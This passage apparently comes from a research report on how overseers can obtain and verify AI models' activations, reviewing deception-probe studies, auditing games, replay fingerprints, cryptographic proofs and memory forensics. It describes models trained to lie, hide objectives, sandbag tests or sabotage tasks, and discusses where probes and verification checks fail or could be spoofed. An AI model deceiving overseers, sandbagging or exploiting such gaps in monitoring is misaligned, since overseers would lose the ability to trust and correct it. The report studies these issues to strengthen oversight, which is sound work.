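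More transcripts and more access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. For probes with access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. On wrong answers by Llama and Mistral, probes with access to hidden layers did worse than probes with access to only the text and token probabilities. The extra detail probably let the probes fit more closely to one kind of lie.

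*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) identified some of the things that probes detect instead of lies. It tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but they could do this by telling the two sets of instructions apart. When both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually rated the false answers as more honest. In another test, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. Nearly every earlier probe rated the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because it had learned to recognise obedience. A new probe whose training examples separated truth from obedience scored 0.98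 on the character test, but von Klinski and colleagues expect other confusions of this sort to remain.

A model that lies because of its training is closer to what an overseer worries about than one that lies on instruction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models of the first kind, each with a hidden belief or habit that it mentions in its chain of thought but denies to the user. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest replies, where 0.5 is chance. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied on instruction, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on these, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current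 lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

The newest results are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) put together 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, covering many kinds of falsehood. Their probes kept improving as they added data, up to the full set. Goyal and colleagues had added more examples of a single kind of lie, so variety probably matters more than quantity.

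Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. In one test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. Although the wording was identical, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged.

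The experiment also weakens the case for giving overseers activations. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe, so an overseer with output probabilities and no activations would have done just as well.

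Activations helped catch sabotage by AI agents instructed to pursue a secret side task during ordinary work. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions. The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began. But the language models could not see the agents' chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor with full access to the text.

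An overseer may need several probes for different threats. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe improved detection by only 0.032 over a baseline, while matching probes to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. Still, it gives an overseer a reason to ask for the activations themselves, because if the developer sends only the scores of one agreed probe, the overseer can't try a better one.

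Researchers have also shown that training can change a model's activations so that probes miss what they are meant to detect. This limitation applies equally to exported and extracted activations.

### Auditing games

The experiments so far test whether a probe can classify a response. An auditor usually has the harder job of finding a problem without knowing what it is. Researchers simulate this with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it.

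Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams that succeeded had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that could only send queries failed.

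This game is evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't isolate the value of activations. A team with the weights can compute any activations it wants, but it can also retrain or alter the model. A team with the training data may find the hidden objective without looking inside the model. Only one team lacked the weights and training data, and it could have failed for other reasons. A cleaner test would include a team with activations but neither weights nor training data, which is roughly the position of an overseer who receives an export or extracts a record.

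A later game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what activations contributed. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and running deception probes, but classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. The probes did better than the methods based on outputs and correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But they also flagged harmless models that behaved oddly, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them.

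Retraining worked better than reading activations. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Like steering, retraining requires more than a record of activations.

Games with human teams are too expensive to repeat often, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, 16 times for each model and set of tools. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. For this tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things the target has learned to hide in conversation.

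Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. For the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 by chatting with it, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use activations. The agent also missed clues in the tools' output. One tool showed features related to the format of programming tests, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same activations, so these results may understate their value.

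Activations should help most when the model's text reveals least. *How to train your model organism* (2026) partly supports this. It found that an auditing agent limited to outputs did much better on models that mentioned their planted bias in their chain of thought, with a correlation of 0.79 between such mentions and the agent's success. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding tools that use activations lowered an auditing agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

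## Experiments on checking that exported activations are genuine

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, an overseer who receives exported activations must first check whether they are genuine. The main method is replay, which means rerunning the declared model on the same input and comparing the result with what the developer reported.

Most research on replay was motivated by a commercial problem. Many companies rent out access to models with public weights, and their customers can't see whether a company runs the advertised model or a cheaper version. A company that substitutes a cheaper version performs a different computation, whereas a developer that wants to fool a probe might perform the right computation and report false activations. The published methods apply to both cases, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on the first.

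### How replay works

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the procedure for language models.

1. The developer runs the model on a prompt and generates a reply one token at a time. Along the way it saves the activations, or a fingerprint of them.
2. The developer sends the overseer the prompt, the reply and the saved record.
3. The overseer loads the declared weights and feeds in the prompt and the reply together, as if the whole text were a prompt. One pass through the model gives the activation vectors for every token.
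4. The overseer compares these vectors with the reported ones and accepts the record if the difference is below a threshold.

Replay is faster than the original run because a model can process existing text all at once but has to generate new text token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with help from untrusted computers, reports a speedup of up to 100 times. The project replays a random sample of the text these computers generate, pays for batches that pass and penalises batches that fail.

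An overseer can get genuine activations by replaying a record, but replaying every record may take too much compute. The overseer can instead replay a random sample and, if the sample passes, run its probes on the developer's exported activations for the remaining records. The export is also useful if the overseer is not allowed to hold the weights and a trusted laboratory does the replay.

### Why an exact comparison fails

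The same model can give slightly different numbers for the same input, so the overseer can't demand an exact match. A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and because computers round the result of each addition, the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

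*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the order in which a server adds numbers changes with how busy the server is. The server groups requests from different users into batches, and its software uses a different order for different batch sizes. The researchers had a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answer the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave the physicist Richard Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

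The researchers also wrote software that keeps the order fixed. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. An overseer could demand an exact match from a developer that uses such software, but would need the same type of chip and the same program. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real services often mix several of each.

An ordinary cryptographic hash doesn't work as a fingerprint when the activations don't match exactly, because a change in the last digit of one activation changes the hash completely. The fingerprint has to tolerate small differences and still reveal large ones.

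### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. Once every 32 tokens, the developer records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer's activation vector, along with their positions, in 258 bytes. The overseer recomputes the vector and compares the exponent and digits of each value (3 and 3.45 in 3.45 × 10³). The overseer rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

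The test results left a wide gap around that threshold. When Ong and colleagues generated text on one type of chip and replayed it on another, or changed part of the software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even a short one to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect it to have difficulty detecting slight retraining and small changes to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues add that a single threshold for all models fails to catch small deviations, such as storing a model's weights less precisely.

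Activation-DiFR, the fingerprint that Karvonen and colleagues propose, is a random projection. The developer and the overseer use a shared seed to generate the same few random directions, and each computes how far its own activation vector extends along them. This can reduce a vector of 4,096 values to eight numbers. The projection roughly preserves distances between vectors, so the overseer only has to measure the distance between the two short lists.

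The team tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups ran the model correctly but used different chips or software. Others contained a fault, such as 4-bit quantisation, which saves money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens with an AUROC above 0.999, calculated only over thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

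The team's other method, Token-DiFR, uses no activations and needed about 300 tokens to do as well. The overseer repeats the model's random token sampling with the same seed and compares the resulting tokens with the reported ones. A model with a minor fault often picks the same token more than 95% of the time, so most of its tokens give no evidence of the fault.

Activation-DiFR needs 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints to reach the same accuracy. The table compares fingerprint sizes for Llama 3.1 8B. The two smaller fingerprints in the table are the smallest that detected a harder fault with an AUROC of 0.999. In that fault, the model stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens in compressed form.

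| Record | Bytes per token | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer in full | 8,192 | 8.2 GB |
| TOPLOC, standard setting | 8 | 8 MB |
| TOPLOC, smallest sufficient setting | 0.6 | 0.6 MB |
| Activation-DiFR, smallest sufficient setting | 0.3 | 0.3 MB |

Fingerprints can take up less than one byte per token because the developer fingerprints only some tokens. Even the standard TOPLOC fingerprint is only about twice the size of the text. But an overseer can't run a probe on a fingerprint, and has to replay the record to recover the activations.

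The smallest sizes also assume that the overseer has the same type of chip as the developer. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token on matching chips and 7.25 on different ones. For this model, a widely used software library deviated from the others about as much as the compressed results did, and the team left it out of the honest baseline. An overseer would also have to decide which software to include in the baseline, and a developer with unusual software could fail the check despite doing nothing wrong.

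False alarms add up over many checks. In the earlier sampling example, the overseer needed 288 checks to deter falsification, assuming it recognised every false record. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest developer would fail about three of those checks and have a 94% chance of failing at least one. The overseer would need a stricter threshold for flagging records as false, or a second test for records that fail the first.

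None of these experiments included activations that someone had altered to mislead a probe. Ong and colleagues think a smaller model is unlikely to be able to imitate the last layer of a larger one, but they didn't test this. Any check that allows for rounding differences also lets small falsifications through, and neither paper measures how far these could move a probe's score. TOPLOC covers only the last hidden layer, so an overseer whose probe reads a middle layer has to compare the exported vectors from that layer with its own.

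### Committing to the whole computation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for overseers who can't run the model. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each query, it then commits to the trace, which is the complete list of activations. Both commitments use a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes each piece of data and combines the hashes step by step until one short code remains. The developer can later reveal one piece along with the few hashes that connect it to the code, so the overseer can check that the piece matches the code without seeing the rest of the data.

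Once the developer has committed, the overseer picks a random path through the network. The path starts at a neuron in the output layer, moves to one of the neurons that feed into it, and continues down to the input. For each neuron on the path, the developer reveals its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The overseer recomputes each activation from the neuron's inputs and weights, and rejects the trace if any result doesn't match the revealed value.

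A toy network shows why a false output must fail a check at some step. Its inputs are 1 and 2. One hidden unit adds them, each with a weight of 1, to get 3, and the output unit multiplies this by a weight of 2 to get 6. Suppose the developer wants to report 9 instead.

| Reported hidden value | Reported output | Check of the hidden unit | Check of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
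| 3 | 9 | Passes | Fails, since 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 4.5 | 9 | Fails, since 1 + 2 = 3 | Passes |
| 4.5 | 6 | Fails, since 1 + 2 = 3 | Fails, since 2 × 4.5 = 9 |

The developer can make one layer fit the false output, but this moves the error to the other layer. The developer can't move the error into the input, because the overseer knows the input. The last row is closest to activation spoofing, since its output is true and only the hidden value is false.

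In the toy network, every path runs through the only hidden unit, but if a layer has N neurons and only one of them is false, a random path finds it with a probability of at most 1/N. For Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the tests, activation vectors have 4,096 values, so the overseer would need about 1,200 paths for a 25% chance of detection. Each path takes about 3.4 MB of data, which makes about 4 GB for a single reply. A falsification that affects many neurons is much easier to find. Nobody has established how many neurons a developer would have to falsify to mislead a typical probe.

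The security argument assumes that two models with very different outputs also have very different traces. Anchuri and colleagues first tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then showed both pictures of dogs. The early layers behaved almost identically, but the average difference along a path never fell below 0.070 in 176,100 random paths. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

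These results support the assumption but test the protocol only indirectly. The researchers compared the traces of two models, while an overseer has only one trace and checks each value against the values that feed into it. The chat version was also extensively retrained, so the language-model test doesn't cover changes as small as those in research that Anchuri and colleagues cite, where 100 training examples were enough to remove a model's safety training.

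They also tried three ways to forge traces that fit both the declared weights and a wrong output, and none worked. In about 3.5 million paths through the chat model, the average gap between forged and true values was never below 0.37. They warn that stronger attacks may exist.

Anchuri and colleagues prove that the check catches a developer that runs a substantially different model and reports that model's real trace, if the two models' traces differ and random paths are a good test of the difference. The experiments support both conditions for the models tested, but no one has proved that they hold for neural networks in general. For language models, it is not yet known whether the check can catch a developer that invents both the output and the trace. Anchuri and colleagues expect checking a single path to have a very low chance of doing so.

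The method's main advantage is speed. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof by an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds on the same machine, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. However, the path check requires more data than zkLLM's 183 KB proof, and each check reveals some of the weights to the overseer, which a developer with secret weights may not accept.

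In a variant of the method, two servers compute the same reply, and the overseer assumes that at least one is honest. If they disagree, they narrow the dispute to one small step, which settles which server is right. This avoids the statistical assumption, but Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that such schemes require an honest party with the weights and a computation that gives identical results on both machines.

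### What a full cryptographic proof costs

A full proof covers every step of the computation, and the overseer can check it without the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that the proof certifies that the output is exactly what the committed model produces for the declared input. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights. However, the developer has to do a large amount of extra computation for every operation in the model.

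Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2024, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues give the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof. This is probably a mistake, since Peng and colleagues list less than 15 minutes for proving and less than 3 seconds for checking.

Ong and colleagues also estimate that a proof for a 2,000-token reply would take 23 days, because they count a full pass for every token. But one pass can cover many tokens. Solberg's comparison of proving times implies about 2,000 tokens per pass for zkLLM, so the proof would take closer to 13 minutes.

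Proofs became much faster in 2026. Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for the 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving the 288 records from the sampling example would cost about $18 if each were that long. An overseer could therefore afford to demand full proofs for a random sample of records after the developer has committed to all of them, at least for models of this size.

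The fastest reported proving speed for a large model is about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, from FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes. The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. That speed counts every token the model reads, but by default each proof checks only one new token, the most likely one to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Proving is much slower without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a measured speed of 57.1 tokens per minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

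Both Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers, so that rounding no longer causes differences. The proof applies only to this version, which the developer has to serve to users. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An overseer would have to check that its probes still work on the new version.

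The systems also differ in how well they hide the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit, in which the proof itself checks the weights against a commitment made at publication. This design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 TB for a model the size of Maverick.

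These systems certify text and don't give the overseer any activations, so an overseer who wants to run a probe still needs an export or a replay.

### What a passed check shows

A record that passes one of these checks is consistent with the declared weights and input, but this is meaningful only if the weights were fixed in advance. In the toy network, a hidden value of 4.5 and an output of 9 are wrong for hidden weights of 1 and 1 but correct for hidden weights of 1.5 and 1.5, since 1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.5. A developer who could choose the weights after writing the record could make almost any record consistent. The overseer therefore needs either the weights or an earlier commitment to them. Karvonen and colleagues' methods require the weights themselves, so an ordinary customer can't use these methods on a closed model.

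The table shows what each check requires and whether it covers sampling, the step in which the model's probabilities become actual tokens.

| Check | What the overseer holds | Extra data from the developer | Covers sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights | 0.3 to 8 bytes per token (Llama 3.1 8B) | No |
| Token-DiFR | Weights and random seed | None | Yes |
| Path check | Commitment to the weights | 3.4 MB per path | No |
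| FlashProve | Commitment to the weights | 18.8 MB per request | No |
| Sable | Commitment to the weights | 141 MB per 4,096 tokens | Yes |

Sampling matters because a model produces activations for any text it is given, including text that a person wrote. A matching fingerprint shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model wrote it. If a person wrote the text and a probe finds no sign of deception in the activations, the overseer has learned how the model processes that text, but may have learned nothing about what the model would have written.

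The same gap can also hide accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Activation fingerprints would probably have matched throughout, because the bug affected the choice of tokens and the fingerprints describe whatever text results. Token-DiFR is designed to catch such faults. When the developer and the overseer use the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match, which leaves little room for text from another source. But the overseer has to know the developer's exact sampling procedure, and the team didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

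Even an authentic record doesn't show that users get their answers from the declared model. Companies can unintentionally serve a different version. The developer of the open model Kimi K2 compared companies that offer it and found that some companies' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used software tools. A customer of an open model can test for this directly by requesting replies that always use the most likely token and replaying them. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could treat such requests differently from normal ones, so checking ordinary traffic is safer.

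The checks also can't reveal a missing record, because the overseer has nothing to recompute. Sable proves that a reply is complete, whereas FlashProve accepts truncated replies. Neither system shows how many conversations took place. To detect a missing conversation, an overseer would need an independent record of the traffic, such as the one Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would keep.

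## Experiments on reading models from computer and GPU memory

All of these checks start from records that the developer supplies, and an overseer who could read the model from memory would depend less on them. A computer stores the programs it is running, and their data, in main memory. A GPU has separate memory, which usually holds a language model's weights and activations while the model runs. Memory introspection means reading a running program's memory from outside the program. Security researchers have practised it for more than 20 years and have since used related methods to recover neural networks.

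### Watching a computer from outside its own software

The idea came from work on intrusion detectors, which look for signs that an attacker has taken over a computer. A detector that runs on the computer can monitor activity there closely, but an attacker who takes over the computer can switch the detector off or make it send false reports. A detector on the network is harder to attack but can monitor only traffic.

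*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed putting the intrusion detector in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, but software inside the virtual machine can't read or change the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum called this approach virtual machine introspection, and their prototype, Livewire, detected real attacks.

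A hypervisor is also easier to secure than an operating system because it is much smaller. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, compared the hypervisor Xen with the core of the Linux operating system. Xen had 0.5 million lines of code and 24 documented vulnerabilities over about eight years, while Linux had 12 million lines and 903 vulnerabilities.

Using this design for AI oversight requires trusting whoever runs the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum assumed an honest owner and an intruder inside the virtual machine. A developer that owns its servers also controls the hypervisor, so a monitor there would still depend on the developer's honesty. The design fits better if the developer rents its servers from a cloud company willing to run the monitor, or if the overseer can install the hypervisor and confirm that it has not been replaced.

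### The semantic gap

A monitor outside the system sees only bytes, and it cannot tell from two bytes alone whether they are a weight, an activation or part of a user's prompt. This difference between having raw memory and knowing what it means is called the semantic gap. Garfinkel and Rosenblum bridged it with their knowledge of how the operating system arranges its data. They warned that a monitor must treat everything it reads as "tainted", because a compromised system could arrange its memory to mislead the monitor.

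The layout of an operating system's data in memory is complicated and changes often. According to Jain and colleagues, a typical running copy of Linux contained 29,488 core data structures of 231 types. A new version came out every two or three months, and any release could change the layout. Experts who described these structures by hand couldn't keep up, so researchers built tools that derive the layout from the source code or from a clean copy of the system.

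Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of interpreting the memory of a benign system, and they consider it largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the task of interpreting the memory of a system that may be hostile, which was unsolved when they wrote. All the tools they surveyed assumed a benign operating system, at least while the tool was learning the memory layout.

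An overseer faces only the weak problem when the developer runs standard software and consents to an inspection. But a developer willing to falsify an export might also misdescribe or change its memory layout. An overseer that reads memory because it distrusts the developer therefore faces the strong problem, and successful experiments on honest systems provide little evidence about whether that problem can be solved.

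Jain and colleagues suggest a compromise that they call paraverification, in which the watched system supplies evidence that the monitor can check. In the system that inspired the idea, the operating system reports to the hypervisor which application request explains each change to that application's memory, and the hypervisor checks that the change fits the request. A developer could similarly tell an overseer where in memory a layer's activations are. The overseer could read those bytes itself and compare them with a replay, which would expose a false description if the overseer knew the weights and the input.

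The surveyed tools also took between tens of milliseconds and several minutes to search memory, so most searched only at intervals. One kept the slowdown to 1% by searching for 50 milliseconds every five seconds. Searching at intervals can catch malicious software that stays in memory, but it can miss anything that appears and disappears between searches, as most activations do.

### Recovering models from memory images

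*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that outsiders can recover a neural network from memory. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose model keeps learning after the car is sold. If the car misreads a traffic sign and crashes, the manufacturer's stored copy will differ from the model the car was using, so investigators need the version in the car's memory.

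GPU memory is hard to interpret by itself because it holds long runs of numbers with no markers between layers. The software keeps that information in main memory, including each layer's name and shape and where the GPU stores its weights. The researchers copied both memories and used the main memory to interpret the GPU memory. They then ran the recovered model on their own computer, which they call rehosting.

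The experiments covered five model designs, including image classifiers and a model that rates film reviews, in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building neural networks.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Models recovered | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Largest model | 94.6 million weights | 60.3 million weights |
| Time to recover a model | 17 minutes to 5.9 hours | 74 seconds to 11 minutes |

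Every rehosted model had the same accuracy as the original. For example, one traffic-sign model scored 97.3% before and after rehosting. The method also worked on models that were still learning. The researchers copied two such models ten times each, at five-minute intervals, and each recovered copy matched the model's accuracy when the copy was made.

The researchers also tested whether recovering the weights helps an investigation. They trained 24 models on data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misread a sign. A detector that used the recovered weights found the backdoor in all 24, taking about an hour and a half for each. A detector that could only send queries took about two days for each model and found none. The detector that used the weights also raised four false alarms, which the researchers could rule out on closer inspection. They compared only one detector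 of each kind, so the advantage may be larger or smaller with others.

The researchers worked under favourable conditions, running each model on a single computer with one GPU and full control of the machine. Their method assumes a complete copy of memory and a standard, unobfuscated framework. Copying the GPU's memory also stopped the model. An investigator might accept this after a crash, but a company serving millions of users would not.

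Handling another version of a framework took only three to five new descriptions of data structures, which supports Jain and colleagues' view that the weak semantic gap is manageable. A developer's in-house framework would need more work, and the experiments did not include a system that was trying to mislead the investigator.

Oygenblik and colleagues set out to recover weights, and their method would probably not work as well for activations. In TensorFlow, they often found blocks of numbers that had the right shape but were corrupted or no longer in use, up to 849 for one model. They could discard these because each layer has exactly one valid set of weights. Activations from earlier inputs also have the right shape, so an investigator would need another way to tell which input a block belongs to. But the method can recover the input that the model was processing. An investigator who has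 also recovered the weights could rerun the model on that input instead of searching memory for its activations.

Copying memory has become harder since then. Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues (2026) report in *LEMON* that new security features in Linux and Android have made older copying tools "no longer viable", including the one Oygenblik and colleagues used for main memory. *LEMON* presents a replacement, but an overseer's tools could stop working whenever the system's security improves.

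### What GPU forensics has recovered

Earlier work had shown that GPUs keep data after a program has finished with it. Bellekens, Paul and colleagues (2015), in *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, studied how to extract data that previous programs had left in three kinds of memory on Nvidia GPUs. They saw the leftover data both as a security risk, since one user might read another's, and as a source of evidence for investigators.

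Investigators also need to know which program used the GPU. The driver, the software that connects the operating system to the GPU, keeps records that can help. Nvidia's driver was mostly closed-source for years, so outsiders had to do a great deal of reverse engineering to interpret these records. In 2022, Nvidia published the source code of one version of its Linux driver. Bowen, Case and colleagues used this code in *A step in a new direction* (2024) to locate the driver's data structures in main memory. They then matched these to the closed version, in which Nvidia had removed the meaningful names. Some structures in the closed version had no counterpart in the published code.

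The study covered one generation of drivers and one consumer GPU. Bowen and colleagues did not examine the GPU's own memory and recovered no models or activations. For an overseer, the study mainly shows how much a vendor can help by publishing source code, even if most customers run a closed version.

### Conversations recovered from phones

Most recent research on language models concerns personal devices, because a model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no logs with a cloud provider. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, examined the traces left by applications for running models locally. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs on Windows and Linux and recovered readable prompt histories and records of which models had been used. The study excludes cloud services and multi-user servers, which an overseer of a large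 developer would need to inspect.

A study of phones comes closer to recovering activations. When a transformer processes a token, each layer uses the token's activation vector to compute two more vectors, a key and a value. The model uses these again for every later token, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Keys and values are themselves activations, and they stay in memory much longer than most others.

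Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, tested ten Android apps with three small language models. In each of 60 sessions, they held a conversation, deleted it in the app and then copied the app's memory. They recovered all the tokens, keys and values in the context window, the stretch of recent text that the model can use. From the older text that no longer fitted in the window, they recovered an average of 38% of the tokens and 33% of the keys and values, according to their detailed results. (The abstract gives slightly different figures.)

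The researchers then loaded the recovered conversations into new sessions and continued them. In a separate test, they asked 450 questions about earlier messages, once in the original sessions and once in the restored ones. Each set of sessions produced 26 invented answers and 9 recall failures, which suggests that the recovered data was accurate.

The conditions were favourable here too. The researchers had administrator rights on the phone, the app was still running, and all ten apps used the same open-source software to run their models. The context windows held only 256 or 512 tokens. Xu and colleagues later adapted their method to an app with different software, but first had to describe its data structures. A busy server would probably keep much less of a deleted conversation because it soon reuses the memory for other users.

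The KV cache is only a partial substitute for the activations that probes usually read. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the earlier storage example, the key and value for one token in one layer together have 2,048 numbers, compared with 8,192 in the activation vector. An overseer would have to train new probes on the keys and values, which would lack some of the information in the activations. The recovered tokens may be more useful, since an overseer with the weights can run them through the model again to recompute the activations.

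### Whether this would work on a large deployed model

No published experiment has recovered a large model from a data centre's memory. Oygenblik and colleagues argue in *AI Psychiatry* that recovery time doesn't depend much on model size. Their results support this only for models with 0.9 to 95 million weights, and the Llama model is about 740 times the size of the largest model in the paper.

A running model's activations change while its memory is being copied, but its weights stay the same. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, and its standard link to the rest of the machine carries up to 64 GB per second in each direction. Copying the whole memory over this link takes at least 80/64 = 1.25 seconds. A model that produces 50 tokens per second completes about 62 steps in that time. Unless someone pauses the model, activations at the start of the copy come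 from one token and those at the end from a token about 62 steps later.

Activations change quickly as a model runs. When a Llama model with 80 layers generates 50 tokens per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so each layer takes about a quarter of a millisecond. The software normally reuses the same memory for later layers, which overwrites the earlier activations. Some intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory because the chip uses them while they are still in its small internal memory.

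The table compares the kinds of data in the Llama model, assuming the same speed and two H100s that each hold half the weights.

| Data | Size | How long it stays in memory | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | As long as the model is loaded | 1.1 seconds, copying from both GPUs at once |
| Keys and values for 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | Until the server reuses the memory | 0.05 seconds over one link |
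| One token's activation vector from one layer | 16 KB | Roughly a quarter of a millisecond | 0.26 microseconds over one link |

The link is easily fast enough to copy a single activation vector, but it is hard to locate the vector in memory and read it before the model's software overwrites it. A monitor could get the vector's location and timing from that software, but this is nearly the same as having the software export the vector.

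Pausing the model, as Oygenblik and colleagues did, would give the overseer time to read the memory, but each pause captures the memory at only one moment. Collecting the activations from every layer for a 1,000-token reply might take 80,000 pauses. If the overseer copied the whole memory each time, this would take about 28 hours, for a reply that normally takes 20 seconds. An overseer that knew the memory layout could copy much less, but would still have to pause the model at exactly the right points.

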